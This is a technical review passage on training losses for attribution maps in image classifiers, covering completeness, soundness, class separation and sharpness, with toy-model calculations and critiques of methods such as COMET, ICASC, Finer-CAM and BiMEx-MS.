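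$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i (\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-)\Big)$$

Cross-entropy on this prediction is an ordinary classification loss, and the map adds up exactly to the class score whether or not training goes well.

The attributions could still be meaningless. The network is a transformer, in which each patch's numbers depend on all the other patches, so it could read a tumour in one corner and put the whole score on a patch in another. Naouar and colleagues therefore add two losses that use masked images. For a set $S$ of visible patches, the scores imply the prediction

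$$u(S) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i^+ + \sum_{i \notin S} \phi_i^-\Big)$$

- The masking loss hides a random set of patches, runs the network on the masked image, and applies cross-entropy to $u(S)$. This teaches the network to classify images with parts missing.
- The self-explanation loss uses 32 masks per image. For each one, it compares the $u(S)$ implied by the scores from the whole image with the $u(S)$ that the network gives when it actually sees the masked image. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

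In the terms of Madsen and colleagues, the self-explanation loss trains agreement and the masking loss provides validity. Most of what the map reveals about the model must come from these two losses, since the total is right without them. (The formulas don't quite fit together. With nothing hidden, $u(S)$ is the softmax of the sum of the $\phi_i^+$ alone, which is not the sum the classifier uses.)

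Naouar and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training the same architecture with the classification loss alone. Average accuracy over nine medical datasets was 88.5% with all three losses and 88.6% with just the one. The differences ranged from a gain of 2.0 points on retina images to a drop of 2.5 points on breast scans. They give one figure per dataset without error bars, so the individual differences may be noise.

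The maps scored well on insertion area minus deletion area. On blood cells, for example, they scored 65.4, against 36.5 for plain gradients and −7.4 for attention weights. They also led on all nine datasets in a related score that accounts for the size of the attributions, which order-based tests have been criticized for ignoring.

But these are weak competitors, and the paper doesn't test the losses separately. Two of its three reviewers recommended rejection, largely for these reasons. Naouar and colleagues replied that removing either of the masking-based losses makes the explanations collapse, though they gave no numbers. If that is right, a classifier whose attributions always add up to its output can still produce useless attribution maps.

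### Leaving nothing useful outside the map

In the coverage sense, the map is a learned mask $m$ that splits the image into a kept part $m \odot x$ and a remainder $(1-m) \odot x$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Comprehensive Attribution* (Zhang, Lee and Wang, 2024) defines an ideal map by two conditions. Sufficiency means that the kept part contains as much information about the label as the whole image does. Completeness means that the remainder contains no information about the label, so someone who saw only the remainder could do no better than guess.

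Each condition suggests a loss. For sufficiency, one can apply cross-entropy to the classifier's output on the kept part. For completeness, the classifier should be as uncertain as possible on the remainder. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and is largest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Since training minimises the loss, the entropy enters with its sign reversed:

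$$L = -\log p_y(m \odot x) + \lambda_e \sum_k \tilde{p}_k \log \tilde{p}_k$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\tilde{p}_k$ is the probability of class $k$ on the remainder, and $\lambda_e$ is the weight of the completeness term. A variant replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy on the remainder and maximizes it.

The table applies both versions to the first toy model, with removed patches black.

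| Patches kept | $p(A)$, kept part | $p(A)$, remainder | Cross-entropy, kept part | Entropy, remainder | Cross-entropy, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.127 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| All | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

High entropy on the remainder can mean either that no evidence is left or that the evidence left over is balanced. Patches 2 and 3 favour A over B, so keeping both seems the best answer. But the classifier isn't uncertain about the remainder, which includes patch 4, and gives B a probability of 0.731 because patch 4 is evidence for B. Keeping only patch 2 leaves the evidence for A in patch 3 outside the mask, where patch 4 cancels it and the entropy is at its maximum. The loss is lower for patches 2 and 3 when $\lambda_e = 1$ (−0.455 against −0.380),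 but lower for patch 2 alone when $\lambda_e = 2$ (−1.073 against −1.037).

Making the cross-entropy large avoids this problem and favours patches 2 and 3 at any weight. It does so by rewarding a remainder that looks like B over one that looks like nothing, which the definition of completeness does not require.

The example also shows that coverage differs from completeness in the sum sense. The map (4,0,0,0) adds up to A's logit, but the classifier is at chance when only patch 1 is kept and still predicts A when patch 1 is removed. The mask (0,1,1,0) does much better on coverage, but its values add up to 2 rather than 4.

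Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, use the entropy version to train an explainer, a second network that takes an image and outputs one mask per class. Their images can contain several labelled objects, so they merge the masks of all the classes present by taking the highest value at each pixel. The loss on the kept part is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. On the remainder they minimise

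$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \tilde{p}_c \log \tilde{p}_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Their stated aim is to make these probabilities as uniform as possible. If the classifier gives each class its own independent probability, as is usual with yes-or-no questions, this term is smallest when every probability is $1/e$, about 0.37. The explainer would then look for a remainder on which the classifier half-suspects every object, although a remainder with no evidence ought to get a confident "no" for all of them.

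Stalder and colleagues, like Ntrougkas and colleagues in *P-TAME*, add a smoothness penalty and an area penalty to rule out a mask of all ones. Both groups keep the classifier frozen, so the completeness term only affects which parts of the classifier's evidence the explainer shows.

### Training the selector and the classifier together

Zhang and colleagues also train the classifier. Their system, COMET, has three networks:

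- The selector looks at the whole image and outputs the mask. The average pixel value of the dataset fills the hidden places.
- The predictor sees only the kept part and outputs the label.
- The detector is a second classifier that learns from whole images beforehand and then stays fixed. It sees only the remainder.

Writing $x_s$ for the kept part and $x_{1-s}$ for the remainder, the selector and predictor minimise

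$$L = L_P(x_s) - a\,L_D(x_{1-s}) + b\,R$$

where $L_P$ and $L_D$ are the cross-entropies of the predictor and the detector. $R$ is an area penalty that applies only when the mask covers more than a set share of the image. In their experiments $a = 5$, $b = 100$ and the share is 10%.

Zhang and colleagues include the detector term because of a flaw they see in earlier systems of this kind, which reward only the prediction. If a picture shows a dog and the head is enough to identify it, a selector that keeps only the head already has a low loss, and adding the body would barely reduce it. The selection is sufficient but incomplete. They worry about a doctor who looks at a scan with several tumours and sees only one highlighted, because one was enough for the diagnosis. The detector term penalises the selector for leaving out the dog's body, as long as the detector can recognise a dog from it.

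They prove that the best possible selector meets both of their conditions, assuming the detector's probabilities on the remainder are the true ones given what is visible. Such a detector can't do worse than guessing on average. The real detector was trained only on whole images and can do much worse. When it does, training rewards the selector for finding remainders that mislead the detector.

Training the detector on the remainders would bring it closer to meeting the assumption. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, but the score for agreement with object outlines fell from 76.4 to 71.4. They attribute the drop to the detector starting to fit the noise in the remainders and losing its ability to recognise what the selector has missed.

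### How selector and predictor lock each other into noise

The detector also has to prevent a failure that can ruin the training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes it for text classifiers in which a selector picks a few sentences and a predictor labels the text from those alone. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the first is more informative. If the selector happens to start by picking the second, the predictor learns to use only that one. When the selector then tries the first, the predictor does badly, so the selector returns to the second. The predictor, in turn, doesn't benefit from learning to use a sentence the selector no longer picks. Neither can improve by changing alone, which the paper calls interlocking.

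The paper proves that the problem lies in the objective itself. Suppose the selector picks sentence 1 with probability $\pi$ and sentence 2 otherwise. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on the two sentences, so it is a straight line in $\pi$. If the predictor adapts fully to each $\pi$, its loss is given by the lowest of these lines at that point. The resulting curve bulges upwards (it is concave), so its low points are at the ends. One of these low points can be always picking the worse sentence, and gradient descent that starts nearby will stay there.

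Zhang and colleagues measured the same pattern on photographs of nine kinds of object. They trained one predictor on foregrounds and another on backgrounds, then recorded each predictor's cross-entropy on both foregrounds and backgrounds.

| | Predictor trained on foregrounds | Predictor trained on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the foreground | 0.0027 | 0.0298 |
| Selector keeps the background | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |

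The best outcome is for both to use the foreground. But if both use the background and only one switches to the foreground, the loss rises from 0.0080 to about 0.03.

The backgrounds probably carry information about the class, as grass does for a cow, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as pure noise. The cross-entropy of 0.0080 corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct class, which a predictor can't achieve from noise unless it has memorised the images. If so, a map that is complete in the coverage sense would have to include the backgrounds, because shortcuts are part of the evidence. A complete map for Decoy MNIST would likewise have to include both the digit and the grey swatch.

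There are several remedies for interlocking:

- The 2021 paper adds a predictor that sees every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and so never loses touch with the sentences the selector ignores.
- A method called REAL-X trains the predictor on randomly masked images first and trains the selector afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that this cost a lot of accuracy (66% on the nine-class photographs, against 91% for an ordinary network), which they attribute to the difference between random masks and the ones the selector ends up producing.
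- COMET relies on the detector. If the selector keeps noise, the object is in the remainder, the detector recognises it, and the selector's loss goes up.

*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that the existing remedies only reduce the risk of interlocking, and attributes the problem to all-or-nothing masks. With these masks, the selector's choice stays the same for many training steps and then jumps, while the predictor changes smoothly at every step, so the predictor has time to overfit to a bad selection. COMET's masks can take any value between 0 and 1, which should help. But according to the 2021 paper, interlocking should still occur with graded weights if some of them are exactly zero, since the predictor learns nothing about the masked-out parts.

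### What COMET achieved

COMET classified the nine-class photographs more accurately than a ResNet-18 (94.3% against 91.2%), and the gap was much larger on the 60-class NICO++ dataset (56.5% against 40.2%). The larger ResNet-101 did no better than the ResNet-18, so COMET's extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant pixels helps the predictor. Help with ignoring the background should matter most in conditions like these, where all the networks started from random weights and NICO++ had only about 11,000 training images. The gain might be smaller for networks pretrained on millions of photographs.

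The most relevant test of coverage used synthetic plants whose class depends only on the colour of the flower or the stem, so the evidence is known exactly. The score measures the overlap between the map and the coloured part, averaged over thresholds. COMET scored 72.5, B-cos (a network designed to be explainable) 39.2 and Grad-CAM 15.7. When Zhang and colleagues trained COMET on randomly assigned labels, its score fell to 5.8, so the maps depend on what the system has learned and don't just outline conspicuous features. On photographs, agreement with object outlines fell sharply when they set $a$ to zero, which removes the penalty on the remainder.

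They also removed the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and ran the predictor on what was left. Its accuracy on the nine classes fell to 10.6%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 with the top 5% of its Grad-CAM map removed still reached 85.2%. The two classifiers were trained differently, so this comparison has all the problems described in the previous section. COMET's predictor was trained on images in which most pixels were already hidden, so little in its training would have taught it to use the hidden ones. With 20% of the pixels removed, its accuracy was 2.1%, far below the 11% expected from guessing, so the altered images must have been pushing it towards wrong answers rather than just leaving it without evidence.

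A more direct test, which the main experiments don't include, would be to train a new classifier on the remainders and see whether it can beat guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single area threshold doesn't suit objects of different sizes. If a large object doesn't fit inside the permitted area, the selector must leave evidence out.

### Masks that support a wrong label

A mask that keeps enough of an image to produce the right label is weak evidence of what the classifier uses if a mask for a wrong label is almost as easy to find. Gupta and colleagues took a picture of a bird that a classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 99%, while giving "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They searched for a mask that would make the classifier answer "frog" and found one with an insertion score of 0.71. They attribute this to the positions of the hidden pixels,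 which can carry a signal of their own.

They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let $f$ be the probability the classifier gives a label on the intact image, and let $g$ be the insertion score of the map made for that label. Leaving aside small thresholds for very unlikely labels, the definitions are

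$$\text{completeness} = \min(g/f,\, 1), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min(f/g,\, 1)$$

Completeness is low if the map can't reproduce the classifier's confidence in a label, and soundness is low if the map produces confidence the classifier didn't have. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of completeness "sufficiency". It sets no condition on the rest of the input.

In one example, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Masks made with little smoothing score 0.70 and 0.29 on insertion. They have perfect completeness for both labels, but the soundness for "desktop computer" is only about 0.45, because the mask more than doubles the classifier's confidence in that label. With ten times as much smoothing, the scores are 0.65 and 0.15, which slightly lowers the completeness for "desk" and raises the soundness for "desktop computer" to about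 0.9.

The same pattern held over 1,000 photographs, taking the worst label for each. Ten times more smoothing lowered average completeness from 0.87 to 0.84 and raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84. Researchers had previously justified smoothing by how the masks looked, but these results justify it without relying on human taste. However, soundness is easy to get by accident, and one earlier method scored as well because it returned the same mask for every label and never searched for one that supported a wrong label.

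Low soundness can come from real evidence as well as from artefacts. In the first toy model, keeping only patch 4 raises the probability of B from 0.269 to 0.731. Patch 4 is real evidence for B, but the other patches outweigh it. Gupta and colleagues discuss a linear model with the same property. They show that if the mask must be a single unbroken stretch of suitable length, a mask can support the right label, but it is very unlikely that any mask will support the wrong one.

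Gupta and colleagues keep the classifier fixed, but a classifier can also be trained for soundness. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) trains a classifier, Arthur, with two feature selectors. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features to lead it to a wrong one. The input doesn't show which selector chose the features, and Arthur may answer "Don't know". Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class from Merlin's features, and soundness is the probability that it doesn't give a wrong class from Morgana's.

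Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. If pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky, Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. With Morgana, the code fails because she can send Arthur a piece of sea from a picture of an island. In practice, the protection depends on how good Morgana is at finding such features.

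## Separation: different maps for different classes

A classifier with $K$ classes has $K$ logits, so it has $K$ attribution maps for each image. Separation means that these maps overlap little. For example, on a photograph of a cake, the maps for "cake" and "fried egg" should highlight different places.

Separation of maps differs from separation in feature space. Just before the logits, most image networks summarise the whole image as one feature vector. Classes are separate in feature space if images of the same class have similar vectors and images of different classes have dissimilar ones. This separation doesn't determine which parts of an image produced its vector.

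Maps for different classes can also differ just because they come from different images. If one photograph has a cat on the left and another has a dog on the right, the cat map of the first and the dog map of the second won't overlap, but the cat and dog maps within each photograph could still be identical. *Batch-CAM* (Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, 2025) trains on a comparison between images. It averages all the images of a class into a prototype and penalises the difference between the prototype and the Grad-CAM maps of that class. The loss makes maps within a class more alike, but it never computes an image's map for a wrong class, so it can't separate that map from the one for the right class. Accuracy on small pictures of digits and clothes hardly changed (99.72% against 99.71% in one case), and Ignesti and colleagues judged the maps only by eye.

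### The attention separation loss

In *Sharpen Focus* (2018), Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced a loss that penalizes overlap between maps, as part of a method called ICASC. In images that a standard network had misclassified, they found heavy overlap between the Grad-CAM maps for the correct class and the predicted class, and they argued that this confusion causes errors. Misclassified images alone are weak evidence for this claim, since the maps may overlap just as much when the network is right.

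For each training image, the method finds the wrong class with the highest probability, which they call the most confusing class. It then computes the map $A^T$ for the correct class and the map $A^{Conf}$ for the confusing one, and penalises

$$L_{AS} = 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{ij} \min(A^T_{ij}, A^{Conf}_{ij}) \cdot \text{Mask}_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (A^T_{ij} + A^{Conf}_{ij})}$$

Without the mask, this ratio is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they have no location in common. In the first toy model, the maps (2,1,1,0) and (2,0,0,1) overlap only on patch 1, so the ratio is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.571. In the second, (4,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,3) don't overlap, so the ratio is 0.

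The mask limits the penalty to the region where the correct class's map is strong:

$$\text{Mask}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\omega(A^T_{ij} - \sigma))}$$

Here σ is 55% of the map's highest value and ω is 100. The mask is close to 1 above that threshold and close to 0 below it, but it changes smoothly, so the loss remains differentiable. Wang and colleagues use it to reduce background noise. In the first toy model, the mask keeps patch 1 and removes almost everything else, which leaves the overlap at 0.571. If B's weights were (0,1,1,1), the unmasked overlap would still be 0.571, but the masked overlap would be almost zero. The loss therefore permits overlap where the correct class has weaker evidence.

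The formula doesn't rescale the maps, so the overlap also falls if the confusing class's map fades without moving. Multiplying B's weights in the first toy model by 0.1 lowers the overlap from 0.571 to 0.093. It also lowers B's logit from 3 to 0.3, which cross-entropy already rewards. Some of the separation loss's effect on accuracy could come from this extra pressure to lower the strongest wrong class's logit, rather than from a change in which regions the network uses.

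Wang and colleagues apply the loss at two depths of the network. They had noticed that maps from an inner layer, with twice the resolution of the last one, were more separate but also highlighted more background. A second loss, for consistency between layers, is meant to correct this:

$$L_{AC} = \theta - \frac{\sum_{ij} A^{in}_{ij} \cdot \text{Mask}_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} A^{in}_{ij}}$$

$A^{in}$ is the inner-layer map for the correct class, and the mask comes from the last layer. The constant θ is 0.8 and has no effect on the gradients. The fraction resembles relevance mass, except that the network's own last-layer map, rather than an annotator, defines the region. If that map highlights a watermark, the loss pushes the inner map to highlight it too.

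The full objective adds the two separation losses and the consistency loss to the cross-entropy, all with a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues also modify Grad-CAM, because its maps shifted from layer to layer when negative gradients in the background dominated the average. Their version sets negative gradients to zero before averaging the gradients into channel weights, so a channel that counts against a class no longer reduces that class's map.

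### What ICASC achieved

ICASC raised accuracy in every comparison. CUB is a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The ten-crop test combines a network's predictions on ten crops of each image.

| Dataset | Network | Without ICASC (%) | With ICASC (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 72.78 | 76.11 | 3.33 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.51 | 69.90 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ten crops | ResNet-18 | 72.12 | 73.04 | 0.92 |
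| CUB | ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 86.2 | 4.5 |
| CUB | ResNet-101 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 |

The paper's headline gains are 3.33 points on CIFAR-100, 0.92 on ImageNet and 4.8 on CUB. The CUB figure compares a ResNet-101 with ICASC to a ResNet-50 without it, so the gains are a little smaller when the two use the same ResNet. The ImageNet figure holds only with the ten crops. Some baseline figures appear to come from earlier papers rather than new training runs, and none of the results has error bars. An earlier method designed for fine-grained recognition had already reached the same 86.2% and 86.5% on CUB.

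Wang and colleagues added the losses one at a time to the ResNet-50 on CUB. Inner-layer separation alone raised accuracy from 81.70% to 85.15%, which was most of the gain. Adding the consistency loss raised it to 85.77%, and adding last-layer separation raised it to 86.20%. Accuracy also depended on the choice of map. With ordinary Grad-CAM, the full method reached 85.45% on CUB and only 74.02% on CIFAR-100.

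No experiment in the paper measures faithfulness, for example by removing the highlighted pixels and observing the output. One test used the maps as cues for training a segmentation network, where the paper's modified maps scored 57.97 and Grad-CAM scored 56.65. But the classifier in that test was trained on class labels alone, so the test compares two ways of computing a map and doesn't evaluate the separation loss.

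Another test measured how well the probabilities of the correct class and the most confusing class separate over the CUB test images. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues present this as a reduction in visual confusion, but the test uses only the network's outputs, so a network could become more confident while its maps overlapped as much as before. The remaining evidence about the maps is a set of examples. In the cake example, the ordinary network highlighted the centre for both "cake" and "fried egg" and chose the wrong label, while the ICASC network highlighted the centre for "cake" and cream on the right for "fried egg".

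### When two classes share evidence

One illustration in *Sharpen Focus* shows a bird with the maps for its species and for a similar one. At first both maps highlight the head. In the preferred version, the map for the correct species still highlights the head, but the other highlights the lower body.

Suppose, however, that people and networks recognise both species by the head. If a dark cap raises both logits, faithful maps for the two species must overlap there. A loss that forces the maps apart can make the classifier stop using real evidence, or make the maps omit evidence the classifier still uses.

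The toy models show how the first of these can happen. Let patch 1 be the head, which counts equally for both species in the first model but only for A in the second. Suppose an image of a species B bird shows the head and B's own marking in patch 4, but neither of A's markings, so $x = (1,0,0,1)$. The first model gives logits of 2 for A and 3 for B, and correctly predicts B. The second gives 4 for A and 3 for B, and wrongly predicts A, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.313 to 1.313. But the overlap on this image is 0.8 for the first model and 0 for the second. Over this image and the original one together, the combined loss is lower for the second model when λ exceeds 0.73.

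Hiding the evidence is possible because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Add a third class C, a species with a different head, and subtract 2 from every class's weight on patch 1:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Overlap of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2,1,1,0) | (2,0,0,1) | (0,0,0,0) | 0.571 |
| After | (0,1,1,0) | (0,0,0,1) | (−2,0,0,0) | 0 |

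These two classifiers give the same probabilities on every image. In both, blacking out the head of the original image raises the probability of C from 0.013 to 0.090, so the head helps to rule out C. But after the subtraction, the head has no score in the maps for A and B and only a negative score in the map for C, which Grad-CAM would set to zero. Training can make the same change to a deep network with a linear last layer by subtracting one weight vector from all the classes. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that a classifier uses different evidence for different classes, and a fall in overlap doesn't show that its behaviour has changed.

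Maps for two classes can also coincide when the evidence for each class is different. A striped crown might indicate one species and a hooked bill another. Both features could fall in the same cell at the coarse resolution of a network's last layer, and an overlap loss would then penalise the classifier for using two distinct features that are close together.

### Mapping the difference between two classes

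One reply to the shared-evidence objection is to leave the classifier unchanged and explain only why it predicts class A rather than class B. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that Grad-CAM's problem with similar species lies in what it explains rather than how it explains it. Their example is the Blue Grosbeak, which has a blue body like another bird, the Grandala, and differs from it mainly in the wings. On a picture of a Blue Grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body raises both logits. Networks still distinguish such species accurately, which is evidence against treating overlap between maps as a cause of error.

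Finer-CAM replaces the logit $y^c$ of the target class with a difference, $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients are linear, so the weight of each channel $k$ becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d$$

The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. The method doesn't need a picture of a Grandala because the classifier's weights for that class are enough. For the Blue Grosbeak, the new map highlights the wings.

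The subtraction has to come before Grad-CAM's final ReLU. If a region contributes −1 to A and −2 to B, both finished maps are zero there and subtracting them gives zero. Subtracting first gives +1, which correctly shows that the region favours A over B.

In the first toy model with γ = 1, the difference map is (0,1,1,−1), so the shared patch drops out. With only two classes, this map is proportional to the gradient of $p(A)$, which had the better deletion score earlier. The subtraction that hid the head in the three-class example also leaves this map unchanged, but only when γ = 1. With the *Finer-CAM* default of γ = 0.6, patch 1 would score 0.8 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

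With γ = 1, the maps for "A rather than B" and "B rather than A" can never overlap, because each is the negative of the other before the ReLU. An overlap loss on these maps, like a penalty on the completeness of Integrated Gradients, would always be zero and so have no effect on training.

To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues hide the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measure how much further the target's probability falls than that of the most similar class. This relative drop rose from 0.174 for Grad-CAM to 0.192 for Finer-CAM on a set of 525 bird species, and from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB. The ordinary deletion score, which ignores the other class, barely changed (0.079 to 0.076 on the first set, 0.024 for both on the second). Finer-CAM is designed to map the difference between classes that the relative drop measures, so the modest gains mostly confirm that it works as designed.

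A difference map also leaves out evidence that the classes share. If a watermark raised the logits of both species equally, the comparison would remove it from the map, although the classifier might depend on it to tell these birds from all others. Comparing with several classes helps only if the watermark is not also evidence for those classes. Finer-CAM averages over the three most similar classes by default, and these are the most likely to share evidence with the target. Someone looking for shortcuts therefore still needs the overlapping maps.

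### Separating features instead of maps

If overlapping maps came from poorly separated classes in feature space, training the features apart should also separate the maps. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, provide a test of this. They compare cross-entropy with two losses that act on feature vectors. The supervised contrastive loss for image $i$ is

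$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(v_i \cdot v_a / \tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the image's vector, $P(i)$ is the set of other images with the same label, and τ = 0.07 controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar vectors. It pulls same-class images together and pushes all others away. The triplet loss does this with three images at a time: it requires an image to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class, by a set margin. Neither loss refers to positions within an image.

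Networks trained with these losses don't produce logits, so Arrighi and colleagues freeze the trained network, add a linear classifier and compute Grad-CAM through both. The table gives their averages over five training runs on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 classes. Similarity is SSIM, which measures how alike two images are in structure and equals 1 when they are identical.

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
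|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.17 | 85.85 | 82.55 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Map entropy (lower is more compact) | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Similarity of maps after adding noise (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Both losses made the maps for different classes more alike, so separating the features did not separate the maps. One possible reason is that the contrastive network's activity is more compact. If most of it lies on the object, the maps for all the classes must lie there too, because Grad-CAM builds them from the same channels. The similarity after adding noise also rose, which suggests that the maps may vary less in general. The comparison pairs the predicted class with another chosen at random, so it doesn't show what happens with the most confusing class,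 which ICASC targets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, maps for different classes had almost no similarity under any of the losses.

The contrastive network did much better on pixel flipping, which is another name for the deletion test. (The paper's formula gives the area under the drop in the output, for which higher would be better, but its description in words matches the usual test, in which lower is better.) However, the contrastive maps are also more compact, and compact maps tend to score better on deletion. Arrighi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that contrastive training may make a network respond more reliably to altered images. In that case the test has become more accurate, and the maps needn't be more faithful. The contrastive networks were also trained with stronger alterations, including changes of colour and, on ImageNet-S50, blur, so the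 experiment doesn't show that the loss alone caused the better score.

### Mutually exclusive maps in brain scans

Exclusive maps make more sense when the classes in a task cannot overlap. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan, 2026) addresses one such task, outlining several kinds of lesion, such as the core of a brain tumour and the swelling (oedema) around it. Each pixel has one correct label, but the training labels record only which kinds of lesion appear somewhere in a slice of the scan.

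The system, BiMEx-MS, first trains classifiers on these labels and computes maps at four depths of the network. It then freezes the classifiers and trains a component that combines the four maps into one per class. The separation loss for that component is

$$L_{sep} = -\sum_{c \neq c'} \log\big(1 - \cos(v_c, v_{c'})\big)$$

where $v_c$ is the map for class $c$ multiplied, pixel by pixel, by a learned one-channel version of the scan. The cosine is 0 when two vectors are at right angles. That does not guarantee exclusive maps, because positive and negative products can cancel: (1,1) and (1,−1) are at right angles but overlap everywhere. The formula also allows the two vectors to come from different scans. A later step therefore assigns each disputed pixel to a single class, giving priority to the one with the smallest area.

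Another loss in the system separates each class from the background, and a third, the agreement loss, compares the combined area of all the class maps with a separate map of the whole lesion. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of adding these losses with the Dice score, which is the same ratio as the unmasked overlap above but compares a predicted region with the true one. (Here a high value is good.)

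| Lesion | Background separation only | With class separation | With agreement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour core | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| Oedema | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.745 |
| Epidural bleeding | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.623 |
| Bleeding within the brain tissue | 0.622 | 0.576 | 0.615 |
| Bleeding into the ventricles | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| Subdural bleeding | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.704 |

Class separation improved the scores for four kinds of lesion and lowered them for two. Kumar and colleagues explain that the separation loss sets no minimum for the maps, so a class's map can avoid overlap by shrinking. The agreement loss requires every part of the lesion to be covered by at least one class's map. Adding it improved all six scores, although the score for bleeding within the brain tissue remained slightly below its starting point.

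These scores measure localisation, because they compare the maps with outlines drawn by experts. The classifiers are frozen, so the separation loss can't change what they use. A classifier might recognise oedema partly by the tumour core next to it. A faithful map for oedema would then include some of the core, which the exclusive map must leave out.

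## Sharpness: concentrating the map on few features

A map is sharp if most of its attribution falls on few features. One can measure sharpness from a single map, without comparing classes. The usual reason for wanting a sharp map is to help the reader. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, justifies compactness on the grounds that an explanation should not overwhelm its user. This reason applies however the classifier works, so it is no reason to expect a sharper map to be more faithful.

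Four measures of sharpness are common. Let $\phi_i$ be the score of feature $i$, $d$ the number of features, and $q_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$ feature $i$'s share of the total absolute score.

- The L1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes, $\sum_i |\phi_i|$.
- The entropy of the map is $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$. It is 0 bits when one feature has all the attribution and $\log_2 d$ bits when all have the same amount. (The completeness losses used the entropy of the class probabilities, which is a different quantity.)
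- The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 when all the scores are equal and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has everything. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} q_{(k)}\, \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

- The area of a learned mask is its average value. A mask of 0.5 everywhere therefore has the same area as one that keeps half the image and hides the rest.

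The table applies the measures to the maps of A's logit in the two toy models.

| | First model, (2,1,1,0) | Second model, (4,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 4 | 4 |
| Squared length | 6 | 16 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.375 | 0.75 |

By both entropy and the Gini index, the second map is sharper than the first and as sharp as a four-patch map can be. The L1 norm is the same for both maps because it measures total attribution, not how unevenly it is distributed. The squared length, which double backpropagation penalises, is lower for the more spread-out map.

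Entropy and the Gini index can also rank maps differently. The map (11,1,1,1) has a Gini index of 0.536 and an entropy of 1.09 bits, while (1,1,0,0) has 0.5 and 1 bit. The first map is sharper by the Gini index because of its tall spike, and the second is sharper by entropy because of its empty background. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar split on ImageNet photographs. An existing variant of Integrated Gradients did well on the Gini index because its maps had a few extremely large values, although they fluctuated everywhere else. The paper's own method produced maps with a quiet background and no such spikes, and did better on entropy and on how well the map compresses as an image file. The paper computed the Gini index on a different rendering of the map from the other measures, which may account for some of the difference.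 A training loss built on one measure can therefore produce maps that score worse on the other.

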